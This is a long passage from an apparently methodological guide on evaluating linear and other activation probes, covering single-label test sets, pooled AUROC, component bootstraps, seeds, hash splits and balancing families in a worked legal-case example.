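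The eight perfect scores are no more reliable. Suppose a test set has five positive and five negative items, and the probe's true AUROC is 0.95. If the scores for each label follow normal distributions with the same spread, the probe will rank every positive item above every negative one about half the time.

These perfect scores may account for the slight rise in the mean. The 19 AUROCs rose by about 0.11 in total even though foundational rights fell by 0.18, so the other domains gained about 0.3. Eight domains rising from 0.96 to 1.0 would produce that gain. GDPR, with 97 cases left and a stable score, is therefore better evidence than the overall mean that shared rules did little harm.

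### Test sets with only one label

Of the 29 datasets that David and colleagues held out, 13 contain only benign texts and nine contain only malicious ones, so AUROC is undefined for these 22. It can be computed for the other seven, which hold 27% of the texts. The two tool-use datasets on which the linear probe failed almost completely contain only benign texts, so they don't affect its average AUROC.

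Accuracy is still defined for a test set with only one label, but it no longer measures how well the probe separates the two classes. If every text is malicious, accuracy is the share of attacks that the probe detects, so a probe that labels every text malicious scores 100%.

Researchers can avoid undefined folds by pooling the held-out scores from all of them and computing one AUROC. The pooled figure mixes two kinds of comparison:

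pooled AUROC = Σ_f Σ_g P_f·N_g·A_fg / (P·N)

Here P_f is the number of positive items in family f, N_g is the number of negative items in family g, and P and N are the totals. A_fg is the probability that a random positive item from f scores above a random negative item from g. The terms with f = g measure ranking within a family, and the other terms compare items from different families.

Most positive-negative pairs usually compare cases from different families. Suppose contract, injury, employment and privacy each have equal numbers of positive and negative cases. The 240 legal cases then form 14,396 positive-negative pairs, and only 25% of these pairs contain two cases from the same family.

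A probe can get a good pooled AUROC by recognising families. Suppose family A has 40 positive and 10 negative items, and family B has the reverse. If the probe gives every item in A a score of 0.7 and every item in B a score of 0.3, it can't separate positives from negatives within either family, so both within-family AUROCs are 0.5, but the pooled AUROC is 0.80.

Pooled AUROC can also understate how well a probe ranks items within each family. Suppose families A and B each have 25 positive and 25 negative items. In family A, positive items score 0.9 and negative items score 0.7. In family B, they score 0.5 and 0.3. The probe ranks items perfectly within each family, but the pooled AUROC is 0.75 because every negative item in A scores above every positive item in B.

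Cross-validation adds a further problem, because the pooled scores come from several probes and may not share a scale. David and colleagues report both versions for five probe types:

| Probe | Mean AUROC over seven datasets | Pooled AUROC over the same seven | Accuracy on all 29 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, last token | 0.814 | 0.796 | 0.775 |
| Linear, average of last 16 tokens | 0.863 | **0.845** | 0.800 |
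| Small neural network, average over all tokens | 0.844 | 0.747 | 0.798 |
| Attention (learned weights for tokens) | **0.918** | 0.810 | 0.810 |
| MultiMax (strongest response over tokens) | 0.879 | 0.839 | **0.821** |

A different method does best on each measure. The small neural network loses almost ten points of AUROC when the scores are pooled. David and colleagues explain that its ranking within each dataset remains good, but its scores are not comparable across withheld datasets.

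In *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, Kirin (2026) trained a probe to predict whether a model would answer a logic question correctly, using the first 48 tokens of its reasoning, before it stated an answer. The probe's AUROC across questions was 0.758. A probe could achieve this just by recognising hard questions, so Kirin also compared pairs of attempts at the same question, one correct and one incorrect. The probe scored the correct attempt higher in 74% of 73 pairs.

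That result is hard to explain by difficulty, which is the same for both answers. However, the two figures come from different sets of questions, so subtracting one from the other doesn't show how much difficulty contributes. The 74% is also imprecise, with a standard error of about 5 percentage points even if all the pairs are independent.

For issue families, the equivalent is to compute AUROC within each family and average the results. This requires each family to have both labels in the test set of a single probe. The tax family has both only if both of its components are in the test set, which leaves no tax cases for training.

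### Gaps in the training set

The three causes above can change the score even when the probe is fixed, but moving a component out of training also changes the probe itself. Suppose the log-odds from general evidence are normally distributed with standard deviation 2, with a mean of 2 in positive legal cases and −2 in negative ones. A probe that uses only this evidence is right 84% of the time.

If the twelve positive tax cases are in the test set and the eight negative ones are in training, the probe can also learn that tax cases tend to be negative. We approximate the penalty on large weights by adding one imaginary tax case of each label to the training counts. The estimated log-odds that a tax case is positive are then log(1/9), or −2.2. Adding this to the general evidence lowers expected accuracy on the twelve test cases to 46%.

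If training contained no tax cases, the probe would not have this bias, and accuracy would return to 84% as long as the general evidence works the same way in tax. A missing cell can therefore lower accuracy more than a missing family, for much the same reason that contrast pairs can push a score below chance.

Sadhu and colleagues tested whether the general evidence carries over to a new family. They used eleven datasets, four about regulatory compliance and seven about safety.

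| Data used to fit the probe | Mean AUROC on the test datasets |
|---|---|
| The same dataset | 0.849 |
| The ten other datasets | 0.728 |
| Compliance datasets only, tested on safety | 0.552 |
| Safety datasets only, tested on compliance | 0.476 |

Removing one dataset from training lowered the score by 0.12 when related datasets remained. Removing the whole family lowered it to about chance. These two probes had less training data, but that probably matters little, because a probe fitted on only ten pairs from each of ten datasets still averaged 0.707.

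The compliance mean also combines very different results. The safety-trained probe reached 0.784 on one compliance dataset, but 0.294 and 0.314 on two others, where it ranked most pairs in the wrong order.

The leave-one-dataset-out test shows how much a score can vary when coverage changes. In five-fold cross-validation, where training and test sets draw on the same mixture of datasets, David and colleagues' linear probe had an AUROC of 0.998, with a standard deviation of 0.0001 between folds. When one whole dataset was withheld at a time, the standard deviation was 0.164 across the seven datasets for which AUROC could be calculated.

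The paper compares a spread of 0.25 to 0.30 between withheld datasets with one of 0.01 under five-fold cross-validation. The larger figures are for accuracy and the smaller one comes from an AUROC of 99.80% ± 0.01%, so they differ in both measure and unit, though the contrast is still large.

Missing coverage is probably not the only reason. The datasets also differ in difficulty, size and label mix, and ordinary cross-validation may have put similar texts on both sides of the split. But the failures on tool use do look like the result of a gap in coverage. When David and colleagues withheld the larger benign tool-use dataset, the remaining data included 2,500 benign tool-use texts and about 6,000 texts from two collections of attacks on tool-using agents. The probe may have learned to treat descriptions of tools as a sign of malice. David and colleagues draw a similar general conclusion,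 that the probes learned a mixture of intent and the surface features of particular datasets.

### Resampling whole components

A component-level bootstrap estimates the margin of error without a value for ρ. The researcher takes these steps:

1. Keep the held-out prediction for every test item.
2. If the test set has J components, draw J of them at random with replacement. Include all of a component's items each time it comes up.
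3. Compute the score on the resulting set.
4. Repeat this a few thousand times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the scores as a 95% interval.

To compare two probes, the researcher uses the same draws for both and records the difference in score each time. Kirin did this with questions as the components, to measure how much hidden states add to surface features such as answer length and the model's confidence. The experiment used text up to the final-answer line, by which point many answers had already stated a conclusion. On 170 questions, with only about 19 incorrect answers in the held-out part, hidden states raised AUROC by 0.141, with an interval from 0.004 to 0.290. Adding 510 questions changed the estimate to 0.111 and narrowed the interval to between 0.056 and 0.169. Sampling more answers to the original 170 questions would have narrowed it less.

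A plain bootstrap over components also varies the mix of families. If a researcher resamples all 40 legal components together, about 13% of the bootstrap samples contain no tax component. For a claim about these five areas of law in fixed proportions, resampling components separately within each family is better.

This doesn't help when a family has very few components. With the two tax components, a quarter of the draws contain only the positive one, a quarter only the negative one, and half contain both. Tax accuracy can take only three values, and tax AUROC is undefined in half the draws.

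With three components, the bootstrap interval can look reasonable but be nearly uninformative. In another constructed scenario, Baygin and colleagues withhold each of three medical centres in turn and obtain accuracies of 89%, 80% and 61%. Of the 27 equally likely ways to draw three centres with replacement, one contains the weakest centre three times. That is 3.7% of draws, more than the 2.5% cut off at each end, so the interval is 61% to 89%, the full range of the three results. It doesn't allow for a fourth centre with accuracy below 61%.

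A t-interval for the mean of the three accuracies would run from 41% to 112%. Baygin and colleagues consider such an interval unstable with so few centres and report the observed range instead.

Bootstrap intervals are still slightly too narrow with larger numbers of components. For components of equal size, the bootstrap interval is about 22% narrower than a t-interval when there are eight components and 4% narrower when there are 40. The procedure above also keeps the trained probes fixed, so it leaves out the variation from training on different components.

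### How far repeated seeds help

Running the whole experiment with many random seeds shows how much the result depends on the split. Baygin and colleagues illustrate this with a constructed dataset of 120 observations, 20 of them positive. Twenty random splits, each with 18 test observations, gave accuracies from 77.8% to 94.4%, with a standard deviation of 5.3 percentage points. Twenty repetitions of five-fold cross-validation, stratified by label, gave a standard deviation of 1.2 points. The means were almost the same, at 87.8% and 88.3%.

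Baygin and colleagues say stratification removes one source of variation, but the two designs also differ in test size. Every repetition of cross-validation scores all 120 observations. If a fixed classifier were right on 87.8% of them, its accuracy on random test sets of 18 would have a standard deviation of 7.1 percentage points. Even if the classifier were 30 points less accurate on positive observations than on negative ones, putting exactly three positives in every test set would reduce the standard deviation only to 6.8 points. Most of the difference in variation between the designs could therefore come from test size.

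Stratification prevents some nearly useless test sets. Without it, about 15% of random 18-observation test sets contain at most one positive. If there is only one, a classifier can miss it and still reach 94.4% accuracy.

For the legal cases, suppose each seed puts eight of the 40 components in the test set at random. In about 64% of seeds, the test set then has no tax cases. In another 33%, the probe is trained on one of the two tax components and tested on the other, which has the opposite label. In 4%, it is tested on both after training on neither. Averaging over many seeds gives nearly the right share of tax cases, which reduces the effect of the changing mix. But it also combines results from different tasks, and no seed tests the probe on new tax cases after training it on both labels in tax.

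Repetition can't add independent components either. To isolate this effect, take 40 components of six items each, with an accuracy of 0.80, ρ = 0.5 and a probe that doesn't change between splits. A single test set of eight components has a standard error of 0.108. Averaging over R random splits gives

standard error = √(0.0023 + 0.0093/R)

The first term comes from having only 40 components and stays the same for any number of seeds. The second comes from the choice of split.

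| Seeds | Actual standard error | Spread between seeds divided by √R |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.053 | 0.022 |
| 100 | 0.049 | 0.010 |

The last column shows the uncertainty a researcher would calculate by treating the seeds as independent experiments. With 100 seeds, this estimate is too small by a factor of five.

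## Checking a split before training

A researcher can find many causes of an unstable score before training a probe by checking the labels, the metadata and the list of components. The procedure below uses no probe scores, because a researcher who saw them could keep whichever split makes the probe look best. In the earlier example with 40 components of six items, a probe with an expected accuracy of 0.80 would score about 0.91 on the best of five random splits.

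Audits that fit models can reveal more, but they also add a source of error. Ma and Zhang (2026), in *Limited Structural Reliability in Public Educational Prediction Benchmarks*, fitted simple models to 100 random splits of each of seven datasets, then withheld whole groups such as schools or courses. For student grades from two schools, the random splits gave fairly steady results, but R², the share of variance that the model explains, fell from 0.242 to −0.097 when Ma and Zhang withheld a school. In another dataset, R² fell to −2.03 because the features included the name of the withheld group. Removing those columns raised it to 0.484. A check without a fitted model avoids this kind of mistake, but it can't show whether a probe will work on new groups.

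### The procedure

The researcher first chooses the test share q, the largest acceptable deviation d, and the number of components r that each cell needs on each side of the split.

```
 1  state the claim and what must be new in the test set
    choose q, d and r

 2  for each relation, and for all relations together:
        build the components with union-find
 3      record their number, largest share and effective number,
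            for the whole dataset and for each family

    from here on, use the components for all relations together

 4  for each family f and label y:
        count the items of cell (f, y) in every component
 5      if fewer than 2r components contain the cell:
            report that the cell fails

 6  among splits with at least r components of every cell on each side:
        find the smallest possible deviation from q
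    if no such split exists, or the deviation exceeds d:
        report the failure and stop

 7  repeat 1,000 times:
        draw a random split that meets r and d
        record its cell counts and its test components
    keep the first draw as the candidate

 8  search the candidate for relatives on opposite sides,
        using at least one method that step 2 did not use
    if the researcher confirms any:
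        add the missing relation and return to step 2

 9  predict the test labels from family and other metadata alone

10  forecast the standard error, overall and for each family

11  save the split and the conditions for replacing it
```

Step 5 also requires that no component exceed the largest allowance for its cell, as described in the section on balancing. Step 6 is the integer program from that section, with a minimum added to keep small cells in the test set.

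If the dataset doesn't record which case or document each item came from, step 2 can't use that relation. Ma and Zhang counted a dataset without grouping information as a failure by default. The same rule is sensible here, unless the researcher can reconstruct the groups by reading the items.

Building the components separately for each relation shows which relation makes them large. In the MyFixit repair guides, Zheng and Xu lowered the similarity threshold for wording from exact matching to 0.50, and the largest component grew about fourfold, from 0.17% to 0.70% of the passages. Adding the document relation made it about 240 times as large. A researcher who saw only the combined components might have spent time adjusting the threshold, which contributed little to their size.

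### Where the 240 legal cases fail

For the legal dataset, the claim is that the probe works on new cases from the same five areas of law. The target is 20% of each family. Each family's total may differ from that target by up to two cases (d = 2), and each cell needs at least one component on each side of the split (r = 1).

| Issue family | Largest share of the family | Effective number | Target for the test set | Nearest possible total | Result |
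|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract | 6.7% | 15 | 18 | 18 | Passes |
| Injury | 8.3% | 12 | 12 | 10 | Passes |
| Employment | 12.5% | 8 | 8 | 10 | Passes |
| Privacy | 66.7% | 2.0 | 6 | 5 | Passes |
| Tax | 60.0% | 1.9 | 4 | 0 or 8 | Fails |
| Whole dataset | 8.3% | 33.9 | 48 | | |

The figures for the whole dataset look sound, but tax fails at step 5 because each of its cells has only one component.

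Small families have little influence on the overall effective number. If every component belongs to one family, the overall number E satisfies

1/E = Σ_f w_f² / E_f

where w_f is family f's share of the items and E_f is its own effective number. Tax has one twelfth of the items, so its weight w_f² is only 0.7%. Even if all 20 tax cases formed a single component, E would fall only from 33.9 to 30.5, and the largest share would stay at 8.3%.

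The effective number for each family is more informative, but it isn't sufficient either. Privacy's effective number is 2.0, hardly higher than tax's, yet privacy passes because each of its components contains both labels. The table of components by cell in step 4 distinguishes the two families.

Overall summaries also missed an imbalance in a real split, which assigned single items instead of components. *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (2026) divided 762 assignments at random within each university, with 20% for calibration and 80% for testing. The averages of the two sets were within 1.2 marks of each other, and the standard deviations were within 2 marks. But all five Cambridge assignments with a Third, the lowest passing grade, landed in the test set. The calibration set therefore had no Cambridge marks below 52, while the test marks went down to 45. A random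 split like this one would put all five in the test set about 33% of the time (0.8⁵).

### Four criteria for component size

Zheng and Xu apply four criteria to the components from each relation.

| Criterion | Reason for the threshold |
|---|---|
| Largest component at most 1% of items | A deliberately strict test, set in advance |
| Largest component at most 20% | The component should fit in the smallest part of the split, which they set at 20% |
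| Largest component at most one third | The component should fit in one of three equal folds |
| At least 30 effective components | Three folds need at least three groups, and they require ten times that number |

In Zheng and Xu's audit, a single relation passes if it meets at least three criteria, and the combined relations fail if they miss at least three. Zheng and Xu point out that the limits of 1%, 20% and one third all apply to the same statistic, so one very large component counts as three failures.

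The criteria also overlap because the effective number depends on the largest share. If the largest share is s, the effective number is between 1/s and 1/s². A dataset that meets the 1% limit therefore has at least 100 effective components, and one with at least 30 effective components has a largest share of at most 18.3%. The four criteria thus amount to two thresholds, since a relation meets three or more of them exactly when it has at least 30 effective components and misses three or more exactly when its largest component exceeds 20%.

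The legal cases meet every criterion except the 1% limit, so they would pass as a single relation. No dataset with fewer than 100 components can meet that limit, so the limit is unsuitable for many probing datasets.

Zheng and Xu describe the thresholds as operational rules for their own audit, not a general standard. The tenfold margin behind the 30 effective components is a choice, and so is the use of three folds. An ordinary 80/20 split doesn't need the 20% limit, because a larger component can go into training. MyFixit misses all four criteria when both relations apply, with 41.6% of its passages in one component. But its effective number of components, 5.76, implies that no other component holds more than about 1.5%. A researcher could put the largest component in training and fill a 20% test set from the rest, although that test set might not represent the guides in the largest component.

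The six corpora also provide little evidence about where the thresholds should be. With both relations combined, two corpora fail all three criteria (20%, one-third and 30 components) and the other four meet all three, so any one criterion would have picked out the same two corpora.

### What the admissible splits have in common

To illustrate the remaining steps, suppose the researcher continues with the four legal families that passed. A test set within the tolerance must contain three contract components, two injury components, two employment components and one five-case privacy component. There are 455 × 66 × 28 × 2, or about 1.7 million, ways to choose these components.

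| Components | Share of admissible splits that test each one |
|---|---|
| Contract | 20% |
| Injury | 17% |
| Employment | 25% |
| Privacy, five cases | 50% |
| Privacy, 20 cases | 0% |

The privacy component of 20 cases is too large for the test set, so two thirds of the privacy cases never contribute to the score, no matter how many splits the researcher draws. If that component contains the only disputes about workplace monitoring, the score provides no evidence about new disputes of that kind. This is easy to miss when there are many admissible splits, so step 7 records the components as well as the cell counts.

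Randomly drawn splits also need to follow every rule that the claim depends on. *Idioms, Probing and Dangerous Things* (2023) tests whether a probe can recognise idiomatic uses of 28 verb-noun expressions. In the main split, the test expressions have verbs that occur in no other expression, so both the expression and the verb are new to the probe. A second set of experiments repeatedly draws seven expressions at random for testing and trains on the other 21. Many of the 1,184,040 possible draws would put an expression in the test set whose verb also occurs in training. The repeated draws therefore show how much the result varies for new expressions, which supports a weaker claim than testing on new expressions with new verbs.

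### Relatives that the components missed

A search that reuses the relations from step 2 should find nothing, because the split keeps those components whole, but it is still worth running to test the code. To find relations the researcher overlooked, step 8 needs a different method, such as a sentence encoder or a manual reading of the most similar pairs across the split.

The results also need to affect what happens next. Bayizere (2026), in *KinyaMed*, describes an attempt to build a classifier that judges the urgency of patients' messages in Kinyarwanda. The first dataset had a million rows in four languages, which a program made by adding openings, time expressions and closing lines to 184 phrases. One of its two splits withheld whole families of rows, and the program saved several overlap measures with it:

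| Measure | Value |
|---|---|
| Test rows whose phrase also appears in training | 114,321, or 100% |
| Phrases on both sides | 50 |
| Identical texts on both sides | 0 |
| Families on both sides | 0 |

The record correctly listed zero complete messages and zero families shared between the training and test sets, and those were the only two values anyone read. But the phrase determined the label, and every phrase in the test set also appeared in training. The record had included this 100% phrase overlap since the first version of the pipeline. A program that stopped whenever the phrase overlap was above zero would have prevented the problem.

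No similarity threshold would have found all the related phrases in Bayizere's second dataset. Many medical concepts appear there in two forms, one for the patient and one for someone speaking on the patient's behalf. For a fever with a rash, the two forms have a word-level Jaccard similarity of 0.40, far below the near-duplicate threshold of 0.85. Grouping phrases by whether one contained the other separated the two forms for 60 of 61 concepts, although Bayizere notes that the published code can't reproduce this count. Using the authors' own record of which phrases express the same concept solved the problem. The program now stops if that record lists a phrase that is missing from the dataset, since ignoring it could leave related phrases separated.

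The search can fail without an error message. Bayizere's program tried to match rows to their original phrases, but the generator had removed the phrases' final full stops before adding more text. At that time, 57 of the 100 authored phrases ended in punctuation, so many rows matched the wrong phrase. A researcher can test for such errors by planting a few known relatives on opposite sides of the split, such as an exact copy, a copy with changed names and a paraphrase. If the search misses them, finding no other relatives is weak evidence that the split is clean. Rows that the program can't process should count as failures, not as rows without relatives.

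### Predicting labels from metadata

Step 9 measures how well a rule can predict the label without activations. The simplest rule predicts the more common training label in each family. Other rules can use the text's template, source, date or length. The researcher fits each rule on the training set and scores it on the test set.

A result far above or below chance is a warning. If training contained the twelve positive tax cases and the test set contained the eight negative ones, the family rule would get all eight wrong. A high score can occur in a sound dataset, because injury claims might really succeed more often than contract claims. Even then, the researcher needs to show that the probe predicts labels within each family, or at least does better than the family rule.

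The baseline must come from the same test set as the probe's score. Bayizere reports that always predicting the most common class gives an accuracy of 0.50 on the final test set but 0.34 on a wider split of the same data. A probe with an accuracy of 0.50 would be 16 percentage points above the baseline on the wider split but no better than the baseline on the final test set.

The collection method can also reveal an item's label. For *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected 2.8 million texts with records of people's preferences, such as whether moderators removed a post. For some tasks, the removed posts came from existing research datasets, while they downloaded the surviving posts themselves, so differences in formatting could identify the class. They applied the same normalisation to both classes, then checked the result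 by training a simple classifier on short character sequences, keeping related items in one fold. If a task's classes came from different collection systems and it failed this check, they rebuilt it. The legal dataset would need a similar check if successful and unsuccessful claims came from different websites.

### Forecasting the standard error

The researcher can forecast the standard error by putting the planned component sizes into the formula from the previous section. The candidate test set has 43 cases in eight components, three with six cases and five with five. The correlation ρ between the probe's errors is unknown before training, so the forecast should cover a range. At an expected accuracy of 0.80, it is:

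| Correlation within components | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.061 |
| 0.5 | 0.109 |
| 1 | 0.142 |

Even if the errors were independent, a 95% interval would extend about 12 percentage points on each side, so this test set could not reliably distinguish an accuracy of 0.80 from one of 0.70. The forecast for privacy alone is 0.31, but the results could not be used to check it because all five privacy cases come from one component.

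The same calculation can show how large a test set needs to be. Bayizere calculated that if the true accuracy is 0.86, a test set needs 710 independent items to have an 80% chance of showing that accuracy is above 0.82. Bayizere treats this number as a minimum because it assumes no correlation between items. For components of six items with ρ = 0.5, the design effect of 3.5 would raise the requirement to 2,485 items in about 414 components.

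Bayizere's test set has 17,942 rows, but they come from only nine sentences. Four of these describe critical cases, so a classifier that misclassifies every version of one of them gets about a quarter of the critical rows wrong. Bayizere's evaluation program therefore counts distinct sentences and doesn't report a result for any class that has too few.

### Assignment by hash

Saving a random seed makes a split reproducible only while the dataset and code stay the same. If someone adds one item, a seeded shuffle can move many others between the training and test sets. Hashing avoids this because a hash function converts an item's identifier into a number that looks random but is always the same for that identifier. The researcher scales the number to lie between 0 and 1 and assigns the item to the test set if the number is below 0.2. Spangher and colleagues use hashes so that existing items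 don't move between sets as the dataset grows.

A hash-based split keeps items together if they share the value being hashed. *Deep neural networks for direct, featureless learning through observation* (2017) hashes each simulated arrangement of magnetic spins, so identical arrangements always land on the same side. But changing a single spin produces an unrelated hash, as does changing a single letter in a text. To keep near-duplicates together, the researcher has to hash an identifier that the whole component shares.

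Hashing doesn't balance the split. If each of the 40 legal components has an independent 20% chance of being in the test set, the test set has 48 cases on average, with a standard deviation of 16.5. As with random seeds, about 64% of these test sets have no tax cases, and 51% have no privacy cases. Only about 13% include all five families, and most of those include only one of the two tax components.

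*OdysSim* (2026) shows how this can happen in a much larger collection of data for simulating human behaviour. The default rule used hashes to put about 0.5% of the character profiles in each dataset into the test set, along with all their rows. One dataset got no test rows, another got 14, and a third got 4,726 instead of roughly 13,000. For these three, the final split instead takes a fixed number of profiles with the lowest hashes. Another 16 datasets had too few usable profiles to split by profile, so the split hashes their records individually. As a result, 115 of the 6,281 test profiles (1.8%) also appear in training. The share of affected test rows could be higher, because the 16 datasets supply 8.2% of all test rows.

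Hashing works better within groups that the researcher has already balanced. *Switchcraft* (2026) divides a validation set by dataset and difficulty, then uses hashes to assign queries to each half. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) sorts test items by hash, then assigns the amount of evidence shown with each item in balanced blocks, so that every amount occurs a fixed number of times. For the legal cases, the researcher could take the three contract, two injury and two employment components with the lowest hashes, plus the five-case privacy component with the lower hash. This gives the balance from step 6 and leaves the researcher no choice of components.

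Fixing the number of test components makes the split less stable as the dataset grows, because a new component with a low hash can displace one from the test set. A hash threshold avoids that, but with either method, a new item can link two components on opposite sides of the split. The researcher would then have to leave out the new item or move one of the components.

### When to stop changing the split

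The saved file should list each item's identifier, component and side (train or test). The accompanying rule should state how many splits the researcher may draw, which one to use, and what would justify replacing it. Discovering related items on opposite sides is a good reason to replace a split, but a low probe score is not. The rule must also specify the hash function and any text added to the identifiers before hashing, since trying several versions of either is equivalent to trying several seeds.

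If a dataset has more than one saved split, each test set should be used with the training set from the same split. Bayizere's first dataset was split once by family and once by phrase, and 89.2% of the family split's test rows appeared word for word in the phrase split's training set. A model trained on the phrase split and tested on the family split would already have seen most of the test rows.

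Researchers should also decide in advance which result would support their claim. Yen required a probe to do better than random directions in activation space at at least half of the 21 layers. The probe exceeded the 95% range for those directions only at the last layer, where its AUROC for restored and copied years was 0.98. Yen therefore concluded that the evidence did not support a signal across most layers, although the last layer's result looks convincing by itself.

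## What to do when no balanced split exists

Tax failed the check because all its positive cases belong to one component and all its negative cases to another. Privacy passed, but its 20-case component is too large for a 20% test set. A new random seed or a better solver won't fix either problem. The researcher can still rearrange the split, change the claim or collect more cases. No published study appears to compare these options for probes, so the arguments for each are based mainly on calculation.

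### Fewer folds, broader families or balanced labels

Three privacy components are too few for five folds, but the researcher can use three folds instead. Without tax, the other four families divide into folds of 80, 70 and 70 cases, each with 30 contract cases, 20 injury cases, 10 or 15 employment cases and one privacy component. Every privacy case gets a prediction from a probe that trained on other privacy cases, so the researcher can still make a claim about new cases in all four areas. However, each probe trains on about two thirds of the cases instead of four fifths, which will probably lower the score a little, and the probe that scores the 20-case component trains on only ten privacy cases.

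Using fewer folds doesn't balance the tax family. Even with two folds, each probe would train on tax cases with one label and then be tested on tax cases with the other.

Merging families can make a balanced split possible but leave one of the original families out of the test set. Suppose an established legal classification, which the researcher adopted before seeing any scores, treats tax and privacy as one family, disputes with a regulator. The merged family has 50 cases in components of 20, 12, 8, 5 and 5, and the target for the test set is ten. With a tolerance of two cases, the test set can take the twelve positive tax cases, the eight negative ones, or both small privacy components. Only the privacy components supply both labels, which is necessary to put each cell on both sides of the split. The resulting split passes, but its test set contains no tax cases. The researcher can describe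 the result as evidence about new regulatory disputes, but all of that evidence comes from two small groups of privacy cases.

Merging families works better when each one has several components and narrowly misses its target. Choosing which families to merge because the merger makes the split feasible or raises the score is another way of picking a favourable split.

The researcher can also balance only the labels and report each family separately. The 20-case component can then go in the test set, where it would make up 20 of 48 cases. This has little downside for privacy, because the privacy score would still apply to new privacy cases. The overall score would describe an unusual mix of families unless the researcher reweights them.

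Balanced labels can be misleading for tax. Suppose the test set has 24 positive and 24 negative cases, including the twelve positive tax cases. The other 36 cases would be 12 positive and 24 negative. A rule that calls every tax case positive and every other case negative would be right 36 times out of 48. The only tax cases in training are the eight negative ones, so the probe would tend to learn that tax cases are negative.

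### Holding out one family at a time

Withholding a whole family avoids that bias because the training set then contains no tax cases of either label. The researcher trains the probe on 220 cases, scores all 20 tax cases, and repeats this for each of the five families. The results then support a claim about new areas of law rather than new cases in familiar areas. The privacy data could have supported a claim about new cases, which this design gives up. For tax, this is the only one of these designs that tests both labels without training on tax cases of just one label, but the evidence is weak. All 96 positive-negative pairs compare the same two components, so a single difference between them could produce an AUROC near 0 or 1.

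*Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* deliberately tests generalization to new settings by withholding one of its eight scenario types in each fold. If a type occurs under several kinds of relationship between the characters, the fold withholds every version. The final score is the plain average across the eight folds, so each type counts equally however many stories it has. The stories exist in Chinese and English, and the study trains separate probes for each language so that a translation of a test story can't appear in training. The result supports a claim about new settings, based on eight of them, but doesn't directly estimate performance on new stories in familiar settings.

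Holding out a family exposes a probe's dependence on topic but doesn't prevent it. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* makes this point about language learners' essays, where exam prompts tie topic to proficiency level. A probe that relies on topic scores lower on a withheld corpus, but it still learns the same shortcut from the remaining corpora.

A high score on withheld families can also overstate how far a probe generalises. *Rule vs. Consequence* (2026) trained a probe on differently framed moral questions from four sources and withheld each source in turn. Accuracy was at least 0.90 on three sources, and the paper reports a mean of 0.967 that excludes the fourth as anomalous. On newly rewritten questions, the probe's accuracy was only 0.594, while a simple keyword detector reached 0.750. The original sources may share habits of wording that withholding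 one of them doesn't remove.

### Holding out one component at a time

With 40 components, the researcher can train 40 probes, each on all but one component, and pool their predictions on the held-out components. Linear probes need little enough compute to make this practical. The method works well for the privacy family because all 30 cases get a score and the training set always contains other privacy cases with both labels.

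The researcher must still choose how to weight the components. Baygin and colleagues distinguish a pooled score, which weights every case equally, from an equal-group score, which weights every group equally. Suppose accuracy is 60% on the 20-case privacy component and 80% on each of the two five-case components. The pooled accuracy is 67%, and the equal-group accuracy, with each component as a group, is 73%. The pooled figure describes a random case from this collection, while the equal-group figure describes an average component. Both are imprecise with only three components.

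This design badly distorts the results for tax. In the earlier example, general evidence gave positive cases a mean log-odds of 2 and negative cases a mean of −2, with a standard deviation of 2, which alone produces an AUROC of 0.92. But the probe that scores the positive tax component trained on eight negative tax cases, which lowers its log-odds by 2.2. The probe that scores the negative component trained on twelve positive cases, which raises its log-odds by 2.6. The positive cases then average −0.2 and the negative ones 0.6, so the AUROC within tax falls to 0.39. A researcher could easily mistake this for the model's failure to represent tax law.

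### Leaving a family out of the claim

If the researcher excludes the 20 tax cases, 220 cases remain, enough to support a sound claim about new cases in contract, injury, employment and privacy. The exclusion removes 8% of the data, and the study can no longer draw conclusions about tax. The simplest approach is to remove the tax cases from both the training and test sets, since training on them could affect the probe's weights even though the study does not test them. The finished probe can then score the tax cases once, as a separate, exploratory test on a new area of law.

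Cross-validation over components can include privacy. But in a single 80/20 split, the large component is always in the training set, so the claim about privacy should cover only disputes like those in the two small components.

The decision should be based on the table of components per cell, not on the scores, because excluding a source later can complicate the result. *Rule vs. Consequence*, for example, reports a mean of 0.967 over three sources, leaving out a fourth that was anomalous. The paper discloses the anomalous source, but a reader who sees only the mean learns little about performance on a typical new source.

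### Why new cases help and paraphrases don't

Supporting a claim about new tax cases requires collecting more tax cases. Suppose the researcher has the budget for 40 more texts. These could be two paraphrases of each existing tax case, or five cases from each of eight new disputes, with both labels in each dispute. Assume again that the probe is 55% accurate on tax cases and that its errors have a correlation of 0.5 within a component.

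| Tax data | Cases | Components | Effective number | Target for a 20% test set | Nearest total with both labels on each side | Standard error if every case gets a score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing cases | 20 | 2 | 1.9 | 4 | None | 0.27 |
| With 40 paraphrases | 60 | 2 | 1.9 | 12 | None | 0.26 |
| With 40 cases from new disputes | 60 | 10 | 8.8 | 12 | 13 | 0.13 |

Each paraphrase belongs to the same component as the case it rewrites. The two components therefore grow to 36 and 24 cases, but each still has a single label, and the standard error barely changes. The paraphrases may do harm if someone later splits the data by row, because every test case would have more near-duplicates in the training set. They are still useful for testing whether a probe's output changes when only the wording changes.

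New disputes add components, which both balance and precision depend on. At minimum, a feasible split needs one new tax dispute with two positive and two negative cases. This would give each tax cell a second component, and the four cases could form the tax part of the test set. But a score from a single dispute would be too imprecise to support a claim about tax.

The researcher can partly fix this by writing a second version of each tax case, with the facts changed to give the opposite outcome. One component then has 12 cases of each label and the other has eight of each, so a probe can train on both labels in one component and be tested on both in the other. There are still only two components, so the precision problem remains.

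### Designs that prevent the problem

It is easier to put both labels in every component from the start. Řeháček, Dušek and colleagues (2026) did this in *CG-Probes* for much of a dataset about cancer patients' search queries. They trained probes to grade medical urgency, psychological urgency and topic sensitivity from 0 to 2, using text embeddings, which are vectors that each represent a whole query. Without precautions, a probe could predict urgency from the topic, because queries about liver metastases are usually more urgent than queries about parking.

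They grouped 79,658 Czech queries by topic and used a language model to rewrite low-urgency queries as high-urgency ones on the same topic. The probe's direction is the average difference within pairs:

w = (1/N) Σ (embedding of the high-grade query − embedding of the low-grade query)

Subtracting one query from the other removes much of what they share, including the topic. Each topic cluster then went entirely into training, validation or evaluation, so the probe was evaluated only on new topics.

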